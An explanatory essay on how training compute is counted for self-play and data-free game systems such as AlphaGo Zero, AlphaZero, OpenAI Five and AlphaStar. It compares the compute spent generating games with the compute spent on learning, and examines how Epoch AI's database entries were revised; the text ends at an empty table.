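# Counting self-play and other data-free systems in training compute trends

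## Training compute, growth trends and systems that make their own data

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. In *AI and Compute*, OpenAI (2018) listed it as one of three drivers of AI progress, along with algorithms and data, and tracked it because the other two are hard to measure. Training compute for prominent models has multiplied every year since about 2010. Forecasters fit a line to that growth and extend it to estimate the size of future training runs.

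Fitting one trend line assumes that every training compute total measures the same kind of thing, which is doubtful for some systems. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned from 1.2 million photographs that other people had taken and labelled, and its training compute includes none of that work. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, learned from 29 million games it played against itself. Its training compute was on a scale that language models reached only with GPT-3 in 2020, and most of it went into producing the games, because the neural network had to run many times to choose each move.

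### What goes into a total

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, meaning one addition or one multiplication. FLOP/s measures speed in operations per second. OpenAI's early figures are in petaflop/s-days, each a little under 10²⁰ FLOP.

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of additions and multiplications, using adjustable numbers called parameters. Running this computation once is called a forward pass. For AlexNet, the input is a photograph and the output is a guess at what it shows. During training, a backward pass follows, which starts from the error in the guess and works back through the network's layers. For each parameter, it computes how the error would change if that parameter changed slightly. Together, these numbers are called the gradient. The gradient update then changes every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

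The ratio between the compute needed for these steps is fairly stable. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from Epoch AI, the research group that maintains a large public database of training runs, explains why. In each layer, the backward pass needs two calculations, one for the layer's own parameters and one to pass the error back to the previous layer, and each takes about as much compute as the forward pass. The update itself takes little compute, because training usually pools the gradients of many examples before each update. A full learning step therefore takes about three times as much compute as a forward pass. This ratio is a rule of thumb. With small batches, Epoch AI estimates that the backward pass takes three times as much compute as the forward pass for most layers, instead of twice as much.

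This gives the standard formula:

training compute ≈ 3 × FLOP per forward pass × number of examples × number of times training goes through them

To estimate AlexNet's training compute, OpenAI multiplied 1.5 billion FLOP per forward pass by 1.2 million images and 90 epochs, then tripled the result to include the backward pass, which gave about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. It also calculated the total from the hardware, two GPUs running for five and a half days at an assumed third of their peak speed, and again got about 5 × 10¹⁷. The close agreement is lucky, since OpenAI aimed only for accuracy within a factor of two or three.

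The factor of three in the formula assumes that a backward pass follows every forward pass. This holds for a classifier trained on a fixed set of photographs. But when a network plays a game, it uses many forward passes only to choose moves, with no learning step afterward. Each uses a third as much compute as a learning step, but there can be vastly more of them. A self-play system's total compute therefore includes both learning compute, which updates the parameters, and generation compute, which produces the experience that the system learns from.

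### From totals to a growth rate

To fit a trend, researchers plot each model as a point, with its publication date on the horizontal axis and the logarithm of its training compute on the vertical one. On a logarithmic axis equal steps upward stand for equal multiplications, so steady exponential growth appears as a straight line:

log₁₀(compute) = a + b × (date in years)

The slope *b* is the growth in orders of magnitude (OOMs, factors of ten) per year. The yearly growth factor is 10ᵇ, and the doubling time in months is 12 × log₁₀(2) ÷ *b*, or roughly 3.6 ÷ *b*. For growth of 4x a year, the slope is log₁₀(4), or about 0.60 OOMs a year, and the doubling time is 3.6 ÷ 0.60, or six months.

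| Growth per year | OOMs per year | Doubling time | Growth over five years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2x | 0.30 | 12 months | 32x |
| 2.5x | 0.40 | 9.1 months | 98x |
| 4x | 0.60 | 6.0 months | 1,024x |
| 5x | 0.70 | 5.2 months | 3,125x |
| 10x | 1.00 | 3.6 months | 100,000x |

The 5x row is the current figure for frontier language models, measured since 2020, from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* as of November 2026. The 3.4-month doubling time that OpenAI reported in 2018 equals growth of more than 11x a year. Slopes rounded to one decimal place need some caution, because a published "0.4 OOMs a year" is compatible with any doubling time from about 8 to 10 months.

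Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, fitted such lines to 123 milestone systems dating back to 1952. To reflect the uncertainty in their estimates, they multiplied each total by a random number between one half and two and refitted the line on a thousand random resamples of the data. A factor-of-two error moves a point by 0.3 OOMs, which matters little on a chart that spans nearly 20. Leaving out AlphaGo Zero's generation compute would move its point by more than 0.3 OOMs, because generation makes up most of its total.

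### What the trend is for

Forecasters use the slope mainly to predict the size of training runs. Epoch AI (2024), in *Training compute of frontier AI models grows by 4-5x per year*, tested this method on past models. It extended the line at 4x a year from GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in May 2020. This gave 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, and 4 × 10²⁵ for December 2023, when Google released Gemini Ultra. Epoch AI's estimates for the two models were 2 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵. These fall between the predictions at 4x and those at 5x, which would have been 3 × 10²⁵ and 8 × 10²⁵. Small differences in the slope compound, however, so after five years a forecaster who chose 5x expects a run about three times as large as one who chose 4x.

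Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, estimated that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4x a year since 2016. Epoch AI now puts the growth in training costs at 3.5x. It also projected that frontier training runs would reach about nine months by around 2027, after which longer runs would no longer make economic sense. Longer runs had supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so that growth could slow unless developers add chips faster.

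Researchers track training compute because they are interested in capabilities. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis calls compute the best available predictor of what AI systems can broadly do, and Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) relates the same record to how governments should regulate access to computing power. A compute total is useful for these purposes only if it means roughly the same thing from one model to the next.

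### Learning from one's own games

AlexNet's method was supervised learning, in which every example comes with its right answer. Reinforcement learning does without the answers. In the terms that Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, uses, an agent finds itself in some state of an environment, takes an action and may receive a reward. The rule by which it picks actions is its policy, and training adjusts the policy to bring in more reward. In Go the state is the position on the board, an action is a move, and the reward arrives only when the game is won or lost. One complete attempt, here one game, is a rollout. (Go programmers used the same word for the quick random games inside older search methods, and in that sense AlphaGo Zero has no rollouts.)

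An agent gains experience only by acting, and Plaat points out that acting may take a lot of resources. For a Go program, the resource is computation. The program inevitably uses some of it on poor moves, because an agent that always repeats the best move it knows will never find a better one.

In a two-player game the agent also needs an opponent, and in self-play the opponent is a copy or a past version of the same system. AlphaGo Zero's network began with random parameters, so its first games were random too. At each move, Monte Carlo tree search explored possible continuations, using the network to evaluate the positions it reached. The search's move preferences were usually much better than the network's immediate predictions. When the game ended, the rules determined the winner. The program stored every position with the search's preferences and the final result, then trained the network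 to predict both. The improved network guided the search in later games.

AlphaGo Zero drew its training positions from only its most recent 500,000 self-play games, so it had to keep generating new games throughout training as older ones were dropped. AlexNet, by contrast, trained on the same 1.2 million images 90 times.

### Self-play and data-free training

A data-free system trains without human examples. The name is a little misleading, since such a system may learn from an enormous amount of data, all of it generated by computation. Generating that data requires the rules of a game, a simulator, or an automatic checker, such as a program that tests whether an answer to a mathematical problem is correct.

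Silver and colleagues list what people gave AlphaGo Zero: the complete rules of Go, including the legal moves in each position; a scoring method suited to computer play; a network shaped to match the 19 × 19 board; and the fact that a Go position keeps its meaning when rotated or reflected. AlphaZero, its successor for chess, shogi and Go, did not use this symmetry. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) describe it as having no knowledge of the games beyond their rules in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*.

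OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019, had more human help. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) report in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that it learned from self-play, with 80% of games against its current version and 20% against older ones. But the team drew on its familiarity with the game to write a reward function that gave credit for things like collecting resources, and fixed scripts set the order in which the characters bought items.

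Other famous self-play systems started from human examples. Silver and Hassabis (2017) say in *AlphaGo Zero* that earlier versions of AlphaGo first trained on thousands of games played by human amateurs and professionals. AlphaStar, DeepMind's player for the video game StarCraft II, began by imitating replays of human matches and then trained in a league of agents that played one another.

| System | Human examples | Role of self-play | Data-free? |
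| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) and AlphaGo Lee (2016) | Expert moves | Refined the choice of moves; taught the program to judge positions | No |
| AlphaGo Master (January 2017) | Human games set the starting parameters | Further training by AlphaGo Zero's method | No |
| AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero (2017) | None | All training experience | Yes |
| AlphaStar (2019) | Human replays | League play after imitation | No |
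| OpenAI Five (2019) | None | All training experience | Yes, with a hand-designed reward |

All seven systems used self-play, but only three were data-free. A system can also be data-free without using self-play. Plaat describes a 2013 network that learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen, with no human games to copy. Games of that kind often have no opponent for a second copy of the network to play.

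Self-play matters more for compute accounting than the absence of human data. Human examples give a system a head start. When Silver and colleagues trained a network of AlphaGo Zero's design on human games instead, it was stronger at first, but the self-taught player overtook it within 24 hours. A system with such a head start may still use most of its computation to generate games afterwards, as AlphaGo Master did.

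### Counting and sampling

Anyone who fits a trend through these systems has to make two decisions, and published analyses do not always keep them apart.

The height of a system's point on the chart depends on which operations are counted in its total. Sevilla and colleagues, for example, count only the final training run because researchers seldom report earlier trial runs. For AlphaGo Zero, the choice is whether to count all, some or none of the compute used to generate its self-play games.

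The sampling decision determines whether a system is included in the fit. Sevilla and colleagues required their milestone systems to meet criteria such as having more than a thousand citations or clear historical importance. They then removed systems with unusually low compute for their date, but kept those with unusually high compute by default. They also tried leaving AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master out of a separate fit to record-setting models.

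How to count a system's compute and whether to include the system in a trend are separate decisions. A researcher could count every operation AlphaGo Zero performed and then exclude it as atypical, or count only its learning compute and keep it. Epoch AI did the first in its 2024 analysis of how growth at the frontier had changed. It excluded AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master because they are game-playing systems, far from typical of modern machine learning, and because most of their compute went into simulating games to generate data. Epoch AI could also have addressed the second reason by leaving the simulation compute out of the count, which would have kept both systems on the chart at lower values.

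## Where a self-play system spends its computation

Every move in AlphaGo Zero's training games took about 1,600 forward passes through its network. Learning from the resulting position took one forward pass and one backward pass. The AlphaGo Zero paper doesn't give total training compute, but it gives the size of the network and the number of games and updates, which are enough to work out how the total divides between generating games and learning from them.

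### One turn of the loop

The search that picks a move consists of 1,600 simulations. Each simulation starts from the current position and works down a tree of positions that earlier simulations have explored. At every step it takes the move with the highest sum of two numbers, Q and U. Q is the average of the network's evaluations of the positions reached through that move so far. U is a bonus for moves that the search has seldom tried:

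U = c × P × √(visits to all moves from this position) ÷ (1 + visits to this move)

P is the probability the network assigned to the move, and c is a constant. The bonus shrinks each time the search returns to a move, so early simulations follow the network's preferences and later ones depend more on results. When a simulation reaches a position that is new to the tree, the network runs on it once, so a typical simulation contains one forward pass. The network outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win, and the search includes that estimate in the average for each move on the path.

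After the last simulation, the program counts how often the search tried each move. For the first 30 moves of a game, it picks a move at random in proportion to these counts, which keeps the games varied. After that, it plays the move with the highest count. After each move, it searches again for the other side. The game ends when both sides pass, when one resigns, or after 722 moves.

The finished game's positions then join the store of training data. Each update uses 2,048 positions, drawn at random from that store, and changes the parameters to reduce this error:

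error = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + a small penalty on large parameters

Here z is the actual result and v is the network's prediction of it. The sum runs over all possible moves and penalises the network when its move probabilities p differ from the search's visit proportions π.

A third process ran alongside generation and learning. After every 1,000 updates, the new network played 400 games against the best network so far, and it was used for self-play only if it won more than 55% of those games.

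The search takes a lot of computation, but the method depends on it. Silver and colleagues rated AlphaGo Zero's final network at 3,055 Elo without search and 5,185 with five seconds of search per move. On the Elo scale, a gap of 200 points means that the stronger player wins about 75% of the time. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) applied AlphaZero's method to the board game Hex and likewise attributed the method's progress to search playing better than the network alone.

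### Counting AlphaGo Zero's operations

DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero twice, once for three days and once for 40 days with a larger network. The calculation below is for the 40-day run. Its inputs come from the paper, except for the average length of a game, which the paper does not give and which is set here at 200 moves.

The network consists almost entirely of convolutional layers. Each layer applies 256 filters at each of the board's 361 points, and each filter combines 256 numbers from each of nine neighbouring points. One layer therefore needs 361 × 9 × 256 × 256 multiplications, or about 2.1 × 10⁸, and as many additions, which makes 4.3 × 10⁸ FLOP. The network has 40 residual blocks with two such layers in each, so a forward pass takes 80 × 4.3 × 10⁸, or about 3.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP. (The paper's methods section counts the network's opening layer as one of the 40 blocks, which would lower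 the figure by about 2%.)

| | Generation | Learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Positions | 29 million games × 200 moves = 5.8 × 10⁹ | 3.1 million batches × 2,048 = 6.3 × 10⁹ |
| Cost per position, in forward passes | 1,600 | 3 |
| Total, in forward passes | 9.3 × 10¹² | 1.9 × 10¹⁰ |
| Total, in FLOP | 3.2 × 10²³ | 6.5 × 10²⁰ |

Generating AlphaGo Zero's self-play games took about 490 times as much computation as learning from them. Learning made up about 0.2% of the total, so counting only learning would place AlphaGo Zero 2.7 orders of magnitude lower on the chart. A single self-play game took about 10¹⁶ FLOP, so about 45 games used as much computation as AlexNet's entire training.

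Game length is the least certain input. Berner and colleagues' paper on OpenAI Five gives 150 moves as the usual length of a Go game, which would lower generation to 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP. The count also assumes that every simulation needed a forward pass, but simulations that reached the end of a game took their result from the rules. The 40-day run also used a transposition table, which stores evaluations so that the network doesn't have to run again when a different order of moves leads to the same position. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) takes 20% off a similar count for ELF OpenGo, Facebook's open reimplementation of AlphaZero, to allow for such savings. With 150-move games and Wu's discount, generation comes to 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, still nearly 300 times as much as learning.

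The test games, in contrast, raise the total slightly. With 3.1 million updates and a test every 1,000 updates, the networks played about 1.2 million games that were not used as training data. Assuming the same compute per move, these games took about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which is 4% of the compute used to generate training games and 20 times the compute used for learning.

### A check from the hardware

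In *ELF OpenGo* (2019), Tian, Ma and colleagues described AlphaGo Zero's total cost as unknown because DeepMind had not said how many machines played the games. Dan Huang had already estimated that number in *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* (2018), using time per move instead of operations per move.

Huang started with the three-day run, in which the program played 4.9 million games at about 0.4 seconds a move. One machine could make 648,000 moves in 72 hours at that speed. Huang assumed an average game of 211 moves, so the run needed about a billion moves, or 1,595 machines. He assumed that each machine held four TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, for a total of 6,380. For the 40-day run, he doubled the time per move because the network had twice as many layers. At Google's rental price of $6.50 per TPU-hour, that run would have cost about $35 million.

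That price implies 5.4 million TPU-hours. The first-generation TPU had a peak speed of 92 trillion operations a second. If the chips ran at a third of their peak, the fraction that OpenAI assumed for GPUs, they performed about 5.9 × 10²³ operations, just under twice the count calculated from the network's parameters.

Four TPUs per self-play machine is probably too many. The paper mentions a four-TPU machine when it describes AlphaGo Zero's matches against other programs, but it doesn't specify the hardware used for each self-play game. AlphaZero's published figures suggest a single TPU. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero used 5,000 first-generation TPUs to generate 21 million games of Go in 34 hours. Each search of 800 simulations took 0.2 seconds, the same speed per simulation as AlphaGo Zero's. If every TPU ran its own searches, the 5,000 chips made about 3.1 billion moves, or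 146 per game, which is a normal length for Go. The same calculation for chess gives 92 moves per game, also a reasonable length. If four TPUs had shared each search, the Go games would have averaged only 36 moves.

With one TPU per machine, Huang's method gives 1.5 × 10²³ operations and a rental cost of about $9 million. The count of 3.2 × 10²³ lies between the one-chip and four-chip results. The two methods are only partly independent, because both use DeepMind's number of games and similar guesses about game length. Huang's timing does test the amount of computation per move, on which the two methods agree to within about a factor of two.

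### Why search makes the ratio large

The same comparison works for any system that generates its own experience:

generation ÷ learning = forward passes used for generation ÷ (3 × examples learned from)

As long as the same network generates the positions and trains on them, the compute for one forward pass cancels out, so the ratio of self-play to training compute does not depend on the network's size. It depends on how many forward passes the system needs to produce each stored position and how many times it then trains on that position. For AlphaGo Zero, these numbers were 1,600 and about 1.1.

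DQN, the 2013 Atari player, did not use search. It picked each action with one forward pass, stored the outcome and learned from it many times. OpenAI estimated DQN's training compute from five million updates on batches of 32 examples, and left out the forward passes that chose the actions. If DQN took one action per update, those passes used 1 ÷ (3 × 32), or about 1%, as much compute as the learning. At four actions per update, they would have used about 4%, so leaving them out changed the estimate very little.

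DQN and AlphaGo Zero are both reinforcement learning systems, but their ratios differ by a factor of almost 50,000. Most of that difference comes from the 1,600 simulations AlphaGo Zero runs for each move, and the rest comes from how often DQN reused its experience.

| System | Forward passes per stored position | Uses of each position | Generation ÷ learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ELF OpenGo | 1,600 | 0.8 | 690 |
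| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day run | 1,600 | 1.1 | 490 |
| AlphaZero, Go | 800 | 0.7 | 390 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 3-day run | 1,600 | 1.5 | 360 |
| Pgx's AlphaZero-style players | 32 | 1 | 11 |
| OpenAI Five | about 1 | about 1 | about 0.3 |
| AlphaStar | 1 to 2 | 2 | 0.2 to 0.3 |
| DQN | 1 | 32 | 0.01 |

*The Go rows assume 200 moves a game. The DQN row assumes one action per update.*

*Pgx* (2023) presents a set of fast game simulators and uses them to train AlphaZero-style players, on a single GPU for some games. Its searches had only 32 simulations, and training used each position once, so generation took about 11 times as much computation as learning. Jones used searches of 64 positions for Hex, which would make generation about 21 times as much computation as learning if training used each position once. The ratio of generation to learning in AlphaZero's method can therefore vary widely, depending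 on how deeply the user chooses to search.

Self-play does not require search. AlphaGo Fan, the 2015 version, learned to judge positions from games its move-picking network played against itself, with a single forward pass per move. Wu notes that these games were good enough to train a network to judge positions reasonably well. Learning to choose moves is more demanding, because the search has to find better moves than the network would pick without it. Wu cites informal tests in which the best number of simulations for learning moves was close to AlphaZero's 800.

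A system could also lower its ratio by learning from each position more often, but this soon harms training. Tian and colleagues generated about 13 games for every batch that ELF OpenGo learned from. When they let the ratio fall well below ten, training suffered, probably because the network was overfitting the games in its store. Berner and colleagues tested reuse early in Dota 2 training and found that using each piece of experience two or three times could halve the speed of learning, and using it eight times could prevent the system from learning to play competently. Heavy reuse, as in DQN, evidently does not work for every method.

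ELF OpenGo also allows a comparison in hardware, because Tian and colleagues used the same model of GPU for self-play and learning. They assigned 2,000 GPUs to self-play and eight to learning, a ratio of 250 to 1, which is lower than the 690 in the table. The self-play GPUs worked at reduced numerical precision, which is faster, and that may explain part of the gap.

The total computation spent on generation, unlike its ratio to learning, can fall a long way without any loss of playing strength. Wu's KataGo surpassed ELF OpenGo after 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs, using about a fiftieth of the computation. It played 4.2 million games to ELF OpenGo's 20 million, and it started with small networks that needed less computation. It also searched deeply on only a quarter of its moves. For most of the run, it searched up to 1,000 positions in a deep search and 200 in a quick one. That limit averages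 400 per move, compared with 1,600 for ELF OpenGo. But KataGo kept only the deeply searched moves as training examples, so each example required one deep search and about three quick ones. Together these took up to 1,600 forward passes, as many as in AlphaGo Zero. Wu's comparison of the programs counts only the network runs used in self-play and ignores learning, which is reasonable when generation uses so much more computation.

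### AlphaStar and OpenAI Five

The two large video-game systems of 2019 chose their actions without search, so their generation compute is modest compared with AlphaGo Zero's. It is still too large to ignore, and the two systems' papers report it differently.

For OpenAI Five, Berner and colleagues give a total of 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days, or about 6.7 × 10²² FLOP, up to the match against the world champions. This covers only the GPUs that updated the network. The team multiplied the number of gradient steps by the number of those GPUs and by the operations each performed per step. An appendix to the paper states that this was a relatively small part of the whole computing budget, and it breaks down the spending in dollars:

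| Part of the system | Share of cost | In the 770 petaflop/s-days? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPUs updating the network | about 30% | Yes |
| GPUs running forward passes to choose actions | about 30% | No |
| Ordinary processors running Dota 2 | about 30% | No |
| Coordination, testing and other overhead | about 10% | No |

How much the missing forward passes would add depends on whether we count operations or GPUs. OpenAI Five trained on each piece of experience about once, so the passes add roughly a third to the operations, bringing the total to around 1,000 petaflop/s-days. Including them doubles the GPU count, since about as many GPUs chose actions as updated the network. The two measures probably differ because the GPUs that chose actions worked on batches of only about 60 observations, and GPUs handle small batches inefficiently.

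Either correction is small on a logarithmic chart. Adding a third to OpenAI Five's compute raises its point by 0.12 orders of magnitude, and doubling the compute raises it by 0.3. Still, a chart that uses the published 770 petaflop/s-days for OpenAI Five and the full 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP for AlphaGo Zero compares learning compute in one system with mostly generation compute in the other.

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes AlphaStar's training set-up without giving a total of this kind, but it does list the machines. Twelve agents trained at once, each with its own equipment. For each agent, 16 eight-core TPU devices (128 cores in all) chose the actions, and another 128 TPU cores updated the network. About 150 ordinary processors with 28 cores each ran 16,000 StarCraft II matches at the same time. Together,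 the 12 agents used 3,072 TPU cores and about 1,800 ordinary processors.

Measured in operations, acting took a smaller share than this even split suggests. AlphaStar learned from each piece of experience twice, so one forward pass per action gives a ratio of acting to learning of one sixth. The ratio rises to one third if the opponent in each match also needed a forward pass and its moves were not used for training. That is probably still too high, because AlphaStar needed only 55 million of its network's 139 million parameters to choose an action. The rest included the parts that predict the outcome of a match, which are used only in training.

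### Computation outside the network

Counting only the network's FLOP leaves out the computation needed to run the game. For Go this makes little difference. The Go engine in ELF OpenGo takes about 1.2 microseconds to play a move, whereas one of AlphaGo Zero's simulations took about 250 microseconds. With an engine that fast, even a simulation that followed ten moves down the tree would have used around 5% of its time to play them.

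Dota 2 takes far more computation to run. The processors running it cost as much as the GPUs that trained the network. OpenAI Five received the state of the game as lists of numbers. Berner and colleagues decided against having the network read the screen because drawing every frame would alone have multiplied the computing resources the project needed. A count of the network's operations would not include the work of drawing those frames.

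Some game-playing systems don't use a neural network. Libratus, which beat leading professionals at two-player no-limit poker in 2017, computed its strategy with a method called counterfactual regret minimisation. The method repeatedly plays through a simplified version of the game. At each decision it records how much better each alternative would have done, a quantity called regret, and shifts the strategy toward the alternatives with high regret. The results are stored in enormous tables, which serve the same purpose as a neural network's parameters. This is a form of self-play and needs no human games, but it involves no forward or backward passes, so the formula of three forward passes per example does not apply.

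An estimate of the computation used by a program like Libratus has to start from the hardware: the number of processors, their peak speed, the running time and the fraction of peak speed they achieved. OpenAI assumed 17% for CPUs, about half its figure for GPUs. Much of the work in a program like Libratus is looking up and changing table entries, which takes time but few additions or multiplications. Assuming a fixed percentage of peak speed may therefore give a poor estimate of the arithmetic the program performed.

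## The counting rules in use

OpenAI placed AlphaGo Zero at about 300,000 times AlexNet's training compute on its 2018 chart. The ratio is about 1,400 in Epoch AI's current database. Almost all of the gap comes from the self-play games, which OpenAI evidently counted. Epoch AI's current figure is too small to include them.

### Counting operations and timing chips

OpenAI estimated total training compute in two ways. The first counts operations with the standard formula. The second multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time and their utilisation, which is the fraction of peak speed they reach in practice. OpenAI used the first method for most systems and the second for those whose papers gave too little detail. Where it could use both, it checked one against the other.

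| System | Task | Counting operations (petaflop/s-days) | Timing chips (petaflop/s-days) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet (2012) | Classifying images | 0.0054 | 0.0058 |
| Seq2Seq (2014) | Translation | 0.085 | 0.093 |
| VGG (2014) | Classifying images | 0.098 | 0.12 |
| Deep Speech 2 (2015) | Recognising speech | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Neural Architecture Search (2016) | Designing image classifiers | 22 | 31 |

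The two methods' estimates differ by at most about 40%. They are this close because the chips in these systems did little besides learning steps, so both estimates cover the same work. Some of OpenAI's other hardware estimates were rougher. For Google's 2016 translation system, OpenAI multiplied the chip-time figure by about 32 because the production version had trained on far more data than the version in the paper.

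With self-play, the two methods can measure different things. AlphaZero's Go run used 64 TPUs to update the network and 5,000 older ones to play the games. Counting only the updates gives:

700,000 updates × 4,096 positions × 3 × 1.7 × 10¹⁰ FLOP ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP

Timing the 5,000 chips that played, at a third of their peak speed for 34 hours, gives 1.9 × 10²² FLOP, nearly 130 times as much. (Counting the operations in the games directly gave a ratio of 390. The assumed game length and chip utilisation probably explain the difference.)

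The choice of method does not determine whether self-play is counted. The operation count for AlphaGo Zero, 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP, includes it, while Berner and colleagues' chip-time estimate for OpenAI Five leaves it out by counting only the GPUs that updated the network. The methods do differ in their defaults. The standard formula for counting operations has no term for forward passes that lead to no learning step, whereas a chip-time estimate usually starts from the hardware a paper lists, which may well include the machines that played the games.

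OpenAI published no worked calculation for AlphaGo Zero, but its headline ratio implies the total. Multiplying AlexNet's 0.0054 to 0.0058 petaflop/s-days by 300,000 gives 1,600 to 1,700 petaflop/s-days, or roughly 1.4 to 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP. This is a little under half of the full count for AlphaGo Zero, within the factor of two or three that OpenAI aimed for. It is also more than 200 times the learning compute, so it must include the self-play games.

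OpenAI counted only the updates for DQN, which looks inconsistent with this, but choosing actions took so little compute that leaving it out hardly changes the total. OpenAI said it aimed to measure the compute used to train a single model, which it thought was the number most likely to correlate with how powerful the best models are.

### Architecture search as a parallel case

The last system in the table stretches the idea of a single model. In Neural Architecture Search, a small network called a controller proposes a design for an image classifier. The system trains a classifier of that design, measures its accuracy and gives the controller that accuracy as a reward. The controller then proposes better designs. OpenAI assumed 50 passes through 50,000 images for each classifier and counted all 12,800 classifiers that the search tried:

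50 × 50,000 × 10¹⁰ multiply-adds × 2 × 3 × 12,800 ≈ 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP

A single classifier in this calculation takes about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, a third of AlexNet's total. Counting the whole search instead of one classifier raises the point on the chart by 4.1 orders of magnitude, more than counting self-play does for AlphaGo Zero.

The final-run rule of Sevilla and colleagues excludes the trial runs that researchers use to choose settings such as the number of layers. Architecture search automates the same kind of choice. If an engineer had tried 12,800 designs by hand and published the best, the rule would count only that one. OpenAI counted all 12,800 because a program tried them, and Epoch AI apparently does too, since its entry for the search is 2.2 × 10²¹ FLOP.

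One argument for the larger figure is that the controller is itself a learning system and needed the classifiers as experience, just as AlphaGo Zero needed its games. Anyone who accepts this argument should also count AlphaGo Zero's self-play.

A rule that counted only gradient updates would separate the two cases. It would count the training of all 12,800 classifiers, which used backward passes, but not the self-play games, which needed only forward passes. The rule is easy to apply, but it sorts computation by type of arithmetic, regardless of what it contributed to the result. It also conflicts with the final-run rule, which excludes trial runs even though they consist of gradient updates.

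Epoch AI's table also lists a language model from Google Brain's architecture search work, published the same day as the image entry. Its total is 1.0 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, about 200,000 times smaller than the image entry's. A figure that low probably covers only training one finished network, not the search that found it.

### Epoch AI's written rules

Most later trend analyses draw on Epoch AI's database, so its rules matter more today than OpenAI's. The main ones are in *Estimation*, a page of the database's documentation. A model's training compute includes its pretraining and that of any earlier model it uses as a component. For example, OpenAI made InstructGPT by further training GPT-3, so InstructGPT's entry of 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP includes GPT-3's 3.1 × 10²³. Epoch AI counts a combined multiplication and addition as two FLOP. It accepts integer operations for older models that used them and does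 not adjust for numerical precision.

When a paper gives enough detail for either method, Epoch AI prefers to count operations, because a hardware estimate usually requires a guess at utilisation, which is typically 30 to 50% of peak speed in large training runs. Epoch AI uses the standard formula for counting operations, which for AlphaGo Zero gives only the learning compute, 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Someone who applied this formula in the usual way would therefore leave out the compute used to generate the self-play games without having decided to.

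Other parts of the documentation support different counts. Epoch AI's guide to estimating compute describes the usual measure as the FLOP required to train the final version of a system. Training AlphaGo Zero required its self-play games, so on a plain reading their compute belongs in the total. Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, in use in early 2024, told contributors to enter a reported figure or one calculated "via GPU-hours or backpropagation gradient updates", and the same phrase is still in *Records*, the current description of the database's fields. The two methods of calculation give the same answer for AlexNet, but for AlphaGo Zero, GPU-hours on all the machines would give a figure hundreds of times higher than gradient updates.

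None of these documents has a rule on computation that produces training data. The closest is the definition of hardware utilisation in *Records*, which excludes computations that "do not ultimately affect the model". Self-play games affect the model, so that test would include them, but it applies to a different field.

Epoch AI also grades its confidence in each entry, using 90% intervals. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 either way, "likely" within a factor of 10 and "speculative" within a factor of 31. Changing the counting rule moves AlphaGo Zero's entry by much more than a factor of 31.

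### The revised AlphaGo entries

The database's 2022 version listed AlphaGo Zero at about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly the same as GPT-3, and AlphaGo Master at about half that. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You), an Epoch AI report from April 2024, named them as the first two models above 10²³ FLOP. It described their compute as unprecedented, more than ten times that of any earlier model.

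By December 2026, the entries were far lower:

| System | Earlier entry (FLOP) | Entry in December 2026 (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaGo Master | about 1.5 × 10²³ | 3.4 × 10²⁰ |
| AlphaGo Zero | about 3 × 10²³ | 6.5 × 10²⁰ |

AlphaZero's entry is now 1.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP. AlphaGo Zero was previously the largest model of its time by training compute, but its revised figure is about a tenth of that for Google's translation system from the year before. It is also below the table's figure of 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP for AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat Lee Sedol in 2016. The revision also changes fitted growth rates, because AlphaZero and AlphaGo Zero no longer set records.

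Epoch AI's general documentation does not explain the change. None of the three dated entries in its *Changelog* mentions AlphaGo or generated data, though the June 2024 entry mentions updates to the sections on estimating compute. According to *Records*, the reasoning behind individual figures belongs in notes attached to each model's entry, so those notes may explain the change.

The new entries for AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero strongly suggest that Epoch AI now counts only learning compute for these systems. AlphaGo Zero's entry matches its learning compute to two digits. AlphaZero's, at 1.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP, is about a quarter below the 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP calculated from its updates. Epoch AI also lists AlphaZero with 5,064 chips, 5,000 for self-play and 64 for learning. If the new figure covered everything those chips did in 34 hours, they would have run at about 0.2% of their peak speed. This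 is still an inference, and it does not explain why the entries changed. Epoch AI may have decided that self-play does not belong in training compute, or a reviewer may have replaced an old hardware-based estimate with the preferred operation count.

### Does one rule cover the game systems?

The revision removed the mismatch between the entry for AlphaGo Zero, which included the compute used to generate self-play games, and the entry for OpenAI Five, which did not. It is harder to tell whether the same rule now applies to other systems that learn from their own experience, because the table gives total compute without separating generation from learning.

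| System | Entry in December 2026 (FLOP) | What the figure appears to cover |
| --- | --- | --- |
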